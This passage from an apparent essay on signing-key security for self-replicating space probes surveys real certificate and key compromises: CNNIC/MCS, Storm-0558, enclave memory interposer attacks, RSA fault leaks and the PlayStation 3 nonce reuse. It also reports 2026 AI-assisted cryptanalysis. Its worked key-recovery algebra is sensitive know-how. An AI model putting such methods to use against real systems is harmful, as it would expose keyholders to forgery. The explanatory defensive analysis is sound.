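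### A test certificate that worked for any website

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) ran a certificate authority that almost all browsers trusted. On 19 March 2015, it gave an intermediate certificate to MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company, for a short test. The contract allowed MCS to certify only websites whose addresses it had registered, but the certificate let it certify any website.

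MCS put the private key in a firewall, which it considered its most secure system. The firewall could inspect encrypted traffic by generating a certificate for whatever website a user visited and impersonating that site. Companies sometimes use such devices to monitor their staff, but the certificates normally work only on computers that the company has set up to accept them. Certificates backed by CNNIC's certificate would work almost anywhere.

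MCS called the result an accident in an account that Yin (2015), a manager at CNNIC, passed on to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. MCS said an engineer in the test lab had browsed the web with Google's Chrome over the weekend while the firewall's inspection policy was still on. The firewall therefore automatically issued certificates for the sites the engineer visited, including some of Google's.

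Chrome has a built-in list of the keys trusted to certify Google's own sites, and these certificates didn't match it. Google learned of them on Friday 20 March, the day after the test began, according to Langley's *Maintaining digital certificate security* (2015). CNNIC revoked the intermediate certificate on 22 March. Mozilla said it believed the misuse had stayed inside MCS's network, in *Revoking Trust in one CNNIC Intermediate Certificate* (2015).

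The quick discovery owed a lot to luck. Langley thought it likely that the firewall had also issued certificates for other sites, and most sites had no such list in Chrome. If the engineer had visited only those, the certificate might have expired on 3 April without anyone outside noticing. An audit would probably have missed it too. Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015) points out that the rules required auditors to check only one certificate or 3 percent of them each quarter, and that many auditors might not have reported one that had already expired. (This analysis gives the certificate's life as 23 days, but its printed dates are 15 days apart.)

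In *Consequences of mis-issuance under CNNIC*, a discussion on Mozilla's public mailing list, Yin acknowledged that CNNIC had restricted how MCS could use its certificate but not which websites it could cover, relying on its agreement with MCS to limit those. CNNIC's system couldn't write limits on website names into certificates at the time.

An origin would make the same mistake if it programmed A's signing module to license copies at only one star but left the region out of A's certificate. Everything would look normal while the module obeyed its rules, but if someone changed those rules or extracted the key, verifiers at other stars could not tell that A's authority was supposed to stop at its own star. The software that writes certificates must also support every limit before launch. CNNIC could plan an upgrade within weeks of the incident, but a distant factory might produce generations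 of copies before an upgrade arrived.

A factory might test a new signing module with a temporary certificate. If that certificate chains to the real root key, it carries real authority while it is valid, so tests should use a separate root that no operational verifier trusts.

The firewall also shows why a sealed module may not be enough. There is no sign that the private key left the device. The device signed whatever certificates the traffic needed, because its policy required it to. A probe's signing module could fail in the same way if its rules were too loose.

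Mozilla compares the incident with earlier ones, which resemble other mistakes a probe might make. TurkTrust, a Turkish certificate authority, meant to issue ordinary website certificates but issued ones that could sign other certificates, and one of them ended up in an interception device. In a fleet, A might give B the right to certify copies when it meant to give only a licence to operate.

ANSSI, the French government's certificate authority, issued an intermediate certificate to one department, which used it to make another for its firewall. A depth limit of zero would have made browsers reject the second certificate, though the department could still have put the first certificate's key in the firewall. Mozilla later restricted ANSSI's root certificates to .fr and 12 other domains for French territories, the kind of name limit CNNIC had left out.

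### A consumer key that opened government mailboxes

In May and June 2023, hackers known as Storm-0558 broke into email accounts on a Microsoft service. Their targets included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and outside experts, linked the group to the Chinese government in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board reported 22 affected organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

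The intruders got in by signing their own login tokens, which a server accepts as proof of a user's identity. They used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft used separate keys for business and government accounts, so a token signed with the consumer key should not have opened a government mailbox.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why a stolen key for consumer accounts also worked on business accounts. In 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys for both kinds of account in one place, to help applications that served both. Microsoft told developers to check which kind of key had signed a token, but the software library it gave them checked only that the signature was mathematically valid. When the mail system's developers switched to the shared list in 2022, they "incorrectly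 assumed libraries performed complete validation". The stolen key could then open almost any account on the service worldwide.

Microsoft had also failed to retire the key in March 2021, as planned. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the company was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and stopped replacing them altogether that year after the process contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no automatic alert to notify the responsible teams that an old key was still active, so the key kept working for more than two years after the planned date.

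The State Department noticed the break-in before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alarm, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, to detect unusual patterns in a log of who had opened which emails. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers who paid for a premium service. Normal activity had set off the alarm before and might have done so again, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

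Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and did not discover until 26 June that the hackers were signing their own tokens. (In the Board's timeline, Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, which is hard to reconcile with this.) The hackers had been able to read some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days, so the hackers may have started before 15 May, the earliest date Microsoft published.

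Nobody has established publicly how the hackers got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Staff had moved the file from an isolated network to a less secure one, where the hackers later took over an engineer's account. In March 2024, Microsoft corrected this, saying it had found no crash dump containing the key. It still thought operational errors had let the key out of its secure environment.

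Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses about how the signing key was stolen, including a theft by an insider when the key was created and an attack using a quantum computer. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft didn't know how or when the theft happened. The hackers might have had the key for a few weeks or for almost seven years, and they might have taken other keys with it.

A probe's verifier would repeat Microsoft's mistake if it checked every signature in a chain without checking whether each key was allowed to license copies. For example, if a fleet had some keys for approving repairs and others for approving copies, and an engineer merged the two lists to simplify the software, a repair key could license a new probe. The missing check would be easy to overlook if one verifier controlled the factory and another controlled the new copy's power switch, and the designers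 of each assumed that the other checked the limits. Tests with properly issued licences would all pass. To find the fault, someone would have to present a valid signature from the wrong kind of key and see whether the copy started.

Each probe would also pass the fault to its copies. Microsoft could correct its own servers within days, but a fleet's operators would have to correct every probe separately, and some might be out of reach.

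An origin is likely to be tempted to keep an old key for the same reason Microsoft did. A failed replacement could stop all copying in a region, and nobody from home could go and repair it, so keeping the old key might look safer for thousands of years.

### Who would notice a wrongly signed probe

In all three cases, the issuer heard about the problem from someone else. Microsoft learned about Flame from outside researchers, CNNIC heard from browser makers, and the State Department alerted Microsoft to Storm-0558. The origin of a fleet would also depend on others to report problems, and would hear about them much later.

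The software that checked these signatures accepted them, so people noticed the problem by comparing them with other information. Chrome had a separate list of Google's keys, the State Department had a record of what the intruders did, and the researchers could examine infected computers. Similarly, a verifier that accepts a bad licence has no reason to report it, so honest probes would need an independent record of which copies should exist.

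Langley recommended Certificate Transparency, a public record for the web in which authorities list the certificates they issue so that anyone can look for mistakes. A fleet could keep a similar record if every probe had to broadcast each licence as it signed it. Neighbouring probes would keep the announcements and could see, for example, that A had signed a third licence when it was allowed two.

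Such a record would not expose every problem. In the Mozilla discussion, Gervase Markham doubted that it would have exposed the MCS problem much sooner, because the intermediate certificate would not have looked wrong on the list. Only the false certificates for Google's sites would have looked wrong, and Google found those within a day anyway. If a captor controlled A but stayed within the announced limits, a licence that A signed might look just as ordinary.

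A captor who wanted more copies than that would probably keep the extra licences secret, so the neighbours could treat a newcomer with an unannounced licence as suspect. Like a revocation, an announcement travels faster than any probe, so an honest neighbour would normally know about the newcomer before it arrived. A missing announcement could still have an innocent cause, such as a broken transmitter. Asking A for an explanation from 10 light-years away would take 20 years, and by then a machine that could double its numbers every year would have about a million descendants. The neighbour would have to refuse the newcomer at once and risk turning away an honest probe, as the State Department risked another false alarm.

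All of this assumes the star already has an honest probe. A captor could send copies only to unexplored stars, where nobody would examine their licences. Flame's controllers also gained time by limiting where it spread. The first honest probe to meet the captor's line might then find thousands of machines carrying valid licences, signed with a key that someone had misused many generations earlier. The launches might be easier to detect than the licences, since a probe like REPRO burns millions of tonnes of fuel on departure. A 30-gram probe would be much harder to spot.

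Finding out what had happened would be even harder. Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have shown whether hackers took the key in 2021. In the Mozilla discussion, the head of MCS offered to preserve the test lab for two days and warned that the firewall logs might be unavailable after that. The origin's questions about a suspicious copy would arrive far too late to save such evidence, so honest probes would have to keep full records of every licence they accepted. Preferably, they would store copies at several stars, because a captor could erase whatever was stored at one.

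Someone who had deliberately seized a whole planetary system would probably also block its transmissions, including the report, and the neighbours might learn only that the system had stopped transmitting. In the MCS case, the firewall between the engineer's computer and the Internet didn't stop the warning from reaching Google.

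## Signing keys extracted from captured hardware

Microsoft never found out how the Storm-0558 hackers got its key, but in 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two attacks that extracted signing keys from processors Intel and AMD sell for protecting secrets. The attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, each needed less than $1,000 of equipment. Both also required physical access to the computer, which a probe's captor would have.

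The processors offer a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, a protected area where a program can run without the computer's owner reading or changing it. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a cloud company can run such a chip without seeing what its customers compute on it. The chip can also sign an attestation, a statement that it is running the customer's program. A certificate chain links the key that signs it, the attestation key, to the chip's maker.

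Before an honest probe trusts another probe's key, it needs some evidence that the key is inside a sealed module and that the other probe's main computer has no copy. An attestation would provide that evidence, as long as nobody had extracted the key that signs it.

### Reading a key from encrypted memory

A processor keeps much of its working data in separate memory chips, and an enclave encrypts whatever it sends there. Intel's early enclaves, made for PCs, encrypted the same data differently each time and checked whether anyone had altered it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a poster for that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes a later shift to server processors, where enclaves protect whole virtual machines. The makers changed the encryption to suit much larger memories, and the server versions encrypt the same data at the same address the same way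 every time.

Both attacks use an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory and records the traffic. The attacker can't decrypt the traffic but can see when an encrypted value repeats. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the result as a dictionary that matches encrypted values to their meanings. If a step in a calculation can produce only a few values, an attacker who has learned the encrypted form of each can tell which one it produced. When the calculation uses a private key, this may reveal the key.

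| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| What the chips protect | Programs in Intel's SGX enclaves | Also whole virtual machines, under Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Keys recovered | An SGX attestation key | Keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, including some attestation keys |
| What the attestation keys could sign | False statements that a program is running in a genuine enclave | The same, with further use against Nvidia's protected graphics processors |
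| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |

WireTap took about 45 minutes to extract its key, according to Briefly's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The researchers tried the attack on Phala and Secret, two blockchain networks that use enclaves to keep their customers' data private. They signed false attestations to obtain the networks' encryption keys, which let them read private data across each network. The Hacker News (2025) quoted their statement that the stolen key lets any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

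The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail extended the method to newer machines, including AMD processors with Ciphertext Hiding. SecurityWeek added that the attestation keys can help an attacker compromise Nvidia's GPU Confidential Computing, a similar protection for graphics processors, so a stolen key was useful against hardware that the attackers had never opened.

In a fleet, a captor could similarly extract an attestation key from A and use it to certify a thousand ordinary computers as sealed modules. Every probe that relied on these certifications would then trust the captor's machines.

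The experiments are weaker evidence of how easily a captor could extract A's signing key. A signing module does one small job, so a designer could put all its memory on the same chip as its processor. An interposer would then have no outside traffic to record, and a captor would need to open the chip or measure something else, such as its power use. That is harder, though a probe's captor may have much better tools than the second-hand electronics used in the experiments.

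Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that physical attacks of this type were out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Their chips are supposed to resist someone who controls all the software, while the data centre's locks and guards keep out anyone carrying an interposer. That division is defensible on Earth, but there are no guards at another star, so an origin that bought modules on these terms would have no protection against the attack it had most reason to expect.

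### Modules that erase their keys

Some modules are designed to resist physical attack. The strictest level of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, requires an enclosure that detects attempts to get in and erases the keys at once. IBM has sold modules like this since the 1990s. A mesh of fine conductors surrounds the circuits, and sensors detect unusual temperatures, voltages and radiation. A battery powers the memory that holds the keys, and the module erases them if the battery fails, because otherwise a thief could cut the power and then open the module without triggering the erasure.

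On a probe, a module that erases its keys when it detects tampering would need power throughout the flight. It would also need heating, because IBM's sensors treat extreme cold as an attack, since cold memory chips can hold their contents for a while after losing power. Cosmic rays might also set off a radiation sensor. If false alarms came at random, once every 1,000 years on average, only about a third of probes like Freitas's REPRO would still have their keys after an 83-year flight and the 1,000 years it takes to build a first copy. If they came once every 10,000 years on average, about 90 percent would.

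An origin could make the sensors less sensitive, but that would also help a captor. It could put several modules on each probe, but then a captor would get several attempts at extracting a key.

A captor with centuries to spare can keep the module powered while studying its design and building better tools. The extra time is of little use once the module has erased its key.

Spare probes are even more useful, because the captor can practise on them. Suppose each attempt to open a module has a 1 percent chance of getting the key out before the module erases it. A captor with 100 modules has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one key, and one with 300 has a 95 percent chance. The captor's true odds would be better, because this calculation ignores what it would learn from failed attempts.

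Self-replication makes key extraction even easier to practice. If A's factory can build signing modules, whoever captures the factory can build thousands of them, open each in a slightly different way, and see which keys survive. The captor needs to open A's own module only once, after the method works reliably.

A seal also doesn't protect against harmful commands that the module's software accepts. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from an IBM 4758, one of these self-erasing modules, without opening it. They found a series of permitted commands that made the module export its keys under weak encryption, then broke that encryption in about two days with a circuit board that cost roughly $1,000. The attack required an authorized employee's access to the module, which a captor who controls A's main computer might also have.

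### When the factory builds the signing module

IBM and Intel can control how their security hardware is made before they ship it to customers. A probe that makes its own electronics would also make the signing module for its copy, so anyone who captured the probe would decide what goes into that module.

The module could pass every test and still expose B's private key to the captor. It could compute the key from B's serial number and a secret that the captor knows, rather than picking it at random from 2^256 possibilities as an uncompromised module might. B's public key would look as random as any other and its signatures would be valid, but the captor could work out the private key without ever visiting B.

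B's factory might then build C's module with the same fault. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a software version of this problem in 1984. He showed how an altered compiler, the program that turns source code into a working program, could insert a back door into other programs and into every new compiler it produced, while the source code showed nothing wrong. Similarly, B might hold a perfect copy of the origin's blueprint while the tools in its factory made something else.

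When probe A builds probe B, B's signing module can generate its own key. This protects B against someone who captures A later, but not against someone who controlled A while A's factory was making the module.

If A's module came from home or from an uncompromised factory, it could contribute some of the randomness for B's key, so the key would not depend only on a generator that the captor chose. But A's module has to send its contribution over wires that the captor controls, and encryption would not protect it if the captor already knew the secrets in B's module. The method would also fail if B's module transmitted its finished key to the captor. It would help if B's generator was faulty and nobody was listening.

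### Can an older module vouch for a new one?

Perhaps A's module could send B's module a random number to sign, and certify B only if the signature is valid. This would prove that something holds B's private key, but not that the key is inside a sealed module, since a program on A's main computer could also hold the key and sign the number.

Chip makers give each genuine chip an identity key and certify it, so that others can tell the chip from a fake. This assumes that the factory is honest, but a captured probe's factory can't be trusted. A captor could also extract the identity key from one genuine module and use it to pass off fakes as genuine. WireTap demonstrated a similar attack.

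Physical inspection provides better evidence. Suppose A's factory makes 20 modules for B, and an inspector picks 19 at random and cuts them open. If only one module is leaky, it has a 5 percent chance of being the one that goes into B. If all 20 are leaky, the inspector has 19 chances to notice. The test destroys 19 modules, a small loss for a factory that builds whole probes.

The inspector has to be able to recognize a leak. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed how to weaken a random number generator based on Intel's design by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors. The wiring stayed the same, and the output still passed standard tests of randomness. Another group showed the following year that an electron microscope could reveal such changes. Inspection therefore requires good equipment and a reliable record of what an unaltered chip looks like.

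The inspector must also be independent of the captor. If A's computer controls the robot that opens the modules, the captor can make the robot report that they are fine. A visiting probe from another line of descent would be a better inspector, provided it installed the surviving module itself so that nobody could swap the module after the inspection. No such visitor will be available at a star that A is the first to reach.

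A captor can tamper with both a module and its inspection report, so having older modules certify only inspected ones is more promising against mutations than against capture. A worn tool may make faulty modules, but it won't also fake their reports, so this rule could stop many accidental faults from spreading.

### Modules made at home

The origin could avoid the problem by making every signing module itself. Borgue and Hein's proposed probe carries its microchips from home and builds only the heavier parts on site, so it could carry sealed modules too. Each module would generate its key before launch, and the root key would certify that key directly. A would then hand B a finished module without having to certify its key.

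Suppose probe A leaves with 1,023 sealed signing modules. It uses one and gives 511 to each of two copies. Each copy uses one and gives 255 to each of its own two copies, and so on. Counting A as the first generation, probes in the tenth have one module each and none to pass on. The fleet can never have more than 1,023 sealed modules, however many factories it builds.

A bare silicon chip two millimetres square and a fifth of a millimetre thick weighs about 2 milligrams. A stock of 100 billion, one per star, would weigh about 200 tonnes, less than half as much as REPRO's seed. But a self-erasing module also needs a battery and protective mesh. If it could weigh as little as 100 grams, 100 billion modules would weigh 10 million tonnes, nearly as much as the whole of REPRO at launch, fuel included.

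The modules would also have to last far longer than the 5 to 10 years expected of them on Earth, and a probe can't switch off a module that erases its key when it loses power. The origin could stretch the supply by leaving some probes without a module, so that they could explore but not license copies.

The stock limits the number of sealed modules but not what an extracted key can sign. The fleet would still have only 1,023 different signing keys, but a captor could copy one of them to a thousand ordinary computers and license any number of new probes, which honest probes in its region would accept.

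Carried modules make the damage easier to trace. If verifiers accept signatures only from keys that the root certified directly, the thief can't use the stolen key to certify new ones, so every unauthorized licence must be signed with the stolen key itself. An honest probe that learned of the theft could reject all the copies by refusing that one key. With delegated keys, it might have to trace certificates through many generations.

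A captor who seized A on arrival would get 1,022 spare modules, all certified by the root key. If each had a 1 percent chance of yielding its key, the captor would almost certainly extract at least one, since the chance of failing every time is about 1 in 29,000. The origin could withhold the module's blueprint from A's factory so that the captor could not make more to practise on, but the spares would be enough. Dividing the modules among many probes before launch and limiting each module to a small region would be safer, but it would strand modules in regions that turn out to have nothing to mine.

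### Working out the key without opening anything

Seals and inspections help only if an attacker has to extract the signing key from a probe's hardware module. Someone with enough computing power, or a better method, could calculate the private key from the public key without capturing a probe.

The best target for an attacker would be the root key, whose public half every probe carries. Someone who calculated the private half could issue certificates with no limits on depth, region or date, whereas a thief with only A's key would still be bound by those limits.

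In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported such an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that the US government was considering as a standard because it was meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had come through two years of expert review. An AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

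HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The public key describes a lattice in a form that hides its simple structure, and recovering that structure gives the private key. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make this easier, but had not settled whether an attacker could find one. Several copies of Claude worked on the problem together, and one made the crucial idea work after another had rejected it as infeasible.

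The attack roughly halves the effective length of a HAWK key. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, it cuts the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. Larger HAWK keys are still impractical to break, and doubling their length would restore the intended security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

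A captor could in principle get the same advantage by adding computers, but a 67-million-fold increase would take 26 years if their number doubled every year. Claude achieved the advantage in less than three days. For a fleet whose keys have to last for millennia, a new attack may be a greater danger than growth in the captor's computing power, because the origin can plan for that growth by choosing longer keys. Cryptography Engineering (2026), cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, points out that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and combined known tools more thoroughly than human reviewers had.

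### Factoring longer RSA keys

The factoring records of 2026 owe more to computing power. They matter because anyone who factors an RSA public key can work out the private one. *New RSA number factored* reports that on 3 September, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition announced the factors of RSA-260, a challenge number with 260 digits (862 bits). The previous record was 829 bits. Scientific American thought AI had seemingly not helped, but the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) describes the work as AI-assisted.

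Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, which has 896 bits. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, credits Claude's help and lists the two primes, each 135 digits long, so anyone can multiply them and check the answer. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

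RSA keys in use should have at least 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit key by the same method would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or a trillion GPU-years. That is out of reach on Earth, but a captor with a thousand years would need only a billion GPUs. Machines that doubled in number every year could reach that total in 30 years. An origin that used RSA would need much longer keys to protect itself from a rival with self-replicating factories.

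An attacker may not need the private key to forge a signature. Schneier on Security (September 2026) discussed a group that had forged 1,024-bit RSA signatures without factoring, using 1,380 core-years over more than five months. The attack works only on signatures without padding, the extra formatting that real systems add to a message before signing it, so leaving padding out of a probe's design to save memory would be a serious mistake.

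The estimate for 2,048-bit keys also assumes that nobody has a better method, which is now doubtful. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet. They didn't name the affected systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the findings and warned about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". British officials said there was no immediate threat. The 64-byte signatures that would save so much storage on a probe generally use elliptic curves, so an origin should not count on them.

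### Which signatures are still safe

Anthropic and OpenAI said their findings don't affect the government's post-quantum standards. These include ML-DSA, which relies on a different lattice problem from HAWK's. Separate results from Anthropic in November do concern ML-DSA, though only in theory, because they give a quantum algorithm that attacks lattices with the kind of repeating structure ML-DSA uses to keep its keys small.

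The algorithm has an advantage only when the repeating blocks are extremely large, and ML-DSA's blocks have a fixed size of 256 (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a panel of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest version of ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms, so even centuries of effort would not help a captor. A better algorithm might help, and CIRG expects improvements in the near future, but it doesn't know whether they will threaten practical systems.

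| Signature family | What the 2026 results mean for it |
|---|---|
| RSA | Public factoring record now 896 bits; undisclosed weaknesses may affect longer keys |
| Elliptic curves | Factoring is irrelevant; undisclosed weaknesses may affect them |
| HAWK | Effective key length halved; withdrawn |
| ML-DSA and FN-DSA (structured lattices) | HAWK attack doesn't apply; the new quantum algorithm is far from practical |
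| Hash-based (LMS, XMSS, SLH-DSA) | No attack from the HAWK, factoring or lattice results |

Hash-based signatures look the safest because they have no lattice or large product of primes to attack. In its HAWK report, Anthropic mentioned small improvements, of less than tenfold, in attacks on the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon, but the approved hash-based schemes use neither.

CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. A probe's verifier could store two root public keys, one for ML-DSA and one for LMS, and require both signatures on every certificate and licence. An attacker would then have to break both schemes. The two signatures would total about 3,900 bytes, and a chain of 24 certificates would fill about a cubic metre of Ellery's magnetic core memory. A hybrid helps against physical extraction only if the two private keys are in separate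 modules, preferably of different designs, because anyone who opened a module containing both keys would get both.

A hybrid would also reduce the need for updates, which may be impossible. In a press release, the US National Security Agency warns that organizations may be unable to change the signature schemes built into some hardware after they buy it (NSA, 2026). A probe with its root public key in permanent memory is an extreme case. If the origin made that memory changeable, a captor might replace the root key. If the memory is permanent and the verifier requires both signatures, the origin doesn't have to reach every probe when one scheme fails, because the other would still keep forged licences out.

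## Signing keys exposed or misused through random faults

A signing module can leak its private key without being attacked. In some signature schemes, a single computing error or a stuck random number generator lets anyone who sees the resulting signatures calculate the key. Cosmic rays, worn tools and copying errors would affect all probes, so such faults would occur even at stars no captor had reached.

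### Faulty RSA signatures

Many RSA signers save time by splitting the calculation into two halves, one for each secret prime, and combining the results. In the earlier example with the primes 3 and 11, the correct signature for 4 was 16, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 5 when divided by 11. The signer works out those two remainders separately, then finds the number that fits both.

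Suppose a fault changes the second remainder from 5 to 6. The signer then combines 1 and 6 into 28 and releases it as the signature. Anyone checking it cubes 28, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 7 instead of 4, so the signature fails. But 7 minus 4 is 3, which is one of the secret primes. The half of the calculation that used 3 was correct, so the difference must be a multiple of 3. With a full-size key, the difference is an enormous multiple of one prime, but a computer can find that prime almost instantly by calculating the largest number that divides both the difference and the public key.

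Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that random faults can expose signing keys. Even so, *Open to a fault* (Sullivan, Sippe and colleagues, 2022) reported that apparent hardware faults had exposed the private keys behind some website certificates for years.

*Passive SSH Key Compromise via Lattices* (Ryan, He and colleagues, 2023) showed that an eavesdropper can recover a signing key from a faulty signature in SSH, a standard way to log in to a distant computer. SSH had seemed safer because the server signs a digest that depends partly on a secret it shares with the visitor, so an eavesdropper can't directly calculate the discrepancy that would expose the key. But SSH surrounds the digest with fixed padding, so the eavesdropper is missing only the digest itself, which might be 256 bits out of 2,048. A lattice calculation can still find one of the key's prime factors, in about 0.13 seconds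 for a 2,048-bit key.

The group tried the method on records from scans of the Internet between 2015 and 2023.

| What the search covered or found | Number |
|---|---|
| SSH records | 5.2 billion |
| Records with a public key and signature | 3.2 billion |
| RSA signatures | 1.25 billion |
| Invalid RSA signatures | 593,671 |
| Signatures that revealed a private key | 4,962 |
| Different private keys revealed | 189 |

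About one RSA signature in 250,000 exposed a key. The researchers also monitored a campus network, which is a closer test of what an eavesdropper could collect, and found no faulty signatures among about 169,000.

Zyxel firewalls produced 4,873 of the 4,962 revealing signatures. These signatures involved 139 keys, and 133 of those never produced a good signature in any scan, which suggests permanent hardware damage. Another 48 keys came from devices apparently made by Hillstone Networks, and all 48 later produced good signatures, so the fault was temporary. Cisco and Mocana devices accounted for one key each. Ryan and colleagues inferred these causes from the pattern of failures without examining the devices.

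Most of the owners didn't know their keys had been exposed. A typical key stayed in use for about four months after its first faulty signature, and one stayed in use for more than seven years. The researchers couldn't work out whom to warn.

The signer can guard against these faults by checking each signature before sending it. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, has included protection against them since 2001, but the affected devices had no such protection.

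If Probe B's module had this fault, B's licence for Probe C would fail verification and C would stay off. But anyone who obtained the failed licence could calculate B's private key. A verifier that forwarded rejected licences to its neighbours as evidence of a problem would let them calculate the key too.

### The PlayStation 3's repeated number

Sony designed its PlayStation 3 games console to run only software that Sony had signed. At a conference in December 2010, four pseudonymous hackers showed how to calculate Sony's private keys from its signatures (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010, *Console Hacking 2010*).

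Sony used ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme in which every signature needs a fresh secret number. In the notation of Pornin (2013), in *Deterministic Usage of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, the signer calculates

s = (h + x·r) / k

Here h is the digest of the message, x is the private key, k is the fresh secret number, and r is calculated from k. The signer publishes r and s, and anyone can calculate h from the message. The equation still has two unknowns, x and k, so nobody can solve it.

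If the signer uses the same k for two messages, r is also the same, which tells everyone about the mistake. There are now two equations for the same two unknowns:

s₁ = (h₁ + x·r) / k

s₂ = (h₂ + x·r) / k

Subtracting one from the other removes the private key and gives k, which then gives x:

k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

x = (s₁·k − h₁) / r

For example, suppose r is 5, the digests are 10 and 4, and the signatures are 15 and 13. Then k is (10 − 4) / (15 − 13) = 3, and x is (15 × 3 − 10) / 5 = 7. Real signatures use remainders after division by a huge prime, but the algebra is the same.

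Grieu explained on an Internet discussion group that Sony's software had used the same secret number in several signatures. This let anyone sign software that the consoles would accept. Sony could not update or revoke the program that starts the console's other loaders, so it could not fully repair the consoles it had already sold.

This was a programming mistake, not a random fault, but a broken random number generator can have the same effect. *Randomness of random in Cisco ASA*, a set of slides from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the consultancy CryptoExperts, reports repeated secret numbers in about 26 percent of roughly 313,000 certificates from one family of Cisco firewalls, and duplicate keys in about 36 percent.

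Someone who knows k needs only one signature made with it to recover the signing key, so repeating k across several keys can expose them all. If B's module and its siblings started up in the same state, they might use the same series of secret numbers. A captor who extracted B's key could then calculate those numbers from B's signatures and obtain the siblings' keys without going near them. Cisco's *FIPS and Deterministic ECDSA* describes the same danger in virtual machines that start from identical states.

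Pornin recommends calculating k, the secret number used in each signature, from the private key and the message. Different messages then get different values of k even if the random number generator has failed. The module still needs randomness to make its private key, so this would not help a probe whose generator had failed before the probe first powered up.

Checking each signature before release would not have saved Sony, because all its signatures were valid.

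### Which schemes resist these faults

| Scheme | An error while signing | A stuck random number generator while signing |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with fixed padding | Can reveal the key | Harmless, because signing uses no random numbers |
| RSA with random padding | Probably resists the SSH attack | Harmless unless an error also occurs |
| ECDSA with random numbers | Resists the RSA attack | Two signatures can reveal the key |
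| ECDSA with calculated numbers, and Ed25519 | Can reveal the key if the module signs the same message twice, once wrongly | Resists |
| ML-DSA | Resists the RSA attack, but other errors can leak the key if signing uses no fresh randomness | Resists, because it also uses the key and the message |
| LMS and XMSS | Resist the RSA attack, but a second attempt with the same one-time key can allow forgeries | Resist, as long as the record of used keys is correct |
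| SLH-DSA | Can make a one-time key sign two different values, which can allow forgeries | Resists |

An origin that has given up RSA and elliptic curves because of the weaknesses AI found in 2026 would also avoid both of these failures in their original form. It would still need protection against errors, because no replacement is immune to all of them. A module could calculate every signature twice from the same inputs, compare the results, and check the signature before releasing it. If the check failed with LMS or XMSS, the module would have to discard that one-time key and move on to the next.

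### What a mutation could do to signing

A mutation that makes a module leak its key causes harm only if somebody notices the faulty signatures, calculates the key and uses it, though that is much easier than opening a sealed module. The kind of leak affects how far the fault can spread. A permanent fault like the one in the Zyxel firewalls would make B's licences fail, so B would have no descendants to inherit it. A fault like Sony's would leave every licence valid. If it were in the blueprint, B's whole line would go on copying, and every probe in it would expose its key after signing two licences.

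A mutated probe might instead send extra requests to an intact module. Suppose A's module grants a replacement licence whenever A's main computer reports a lost copy. If A's radio receiver breaks, the computer gets no signals from the copies, so it records each one as lost and requests another licence. This could continue for as long as the factory runs. The module would still work correctly and keep the key inside, and every licence would be valid.

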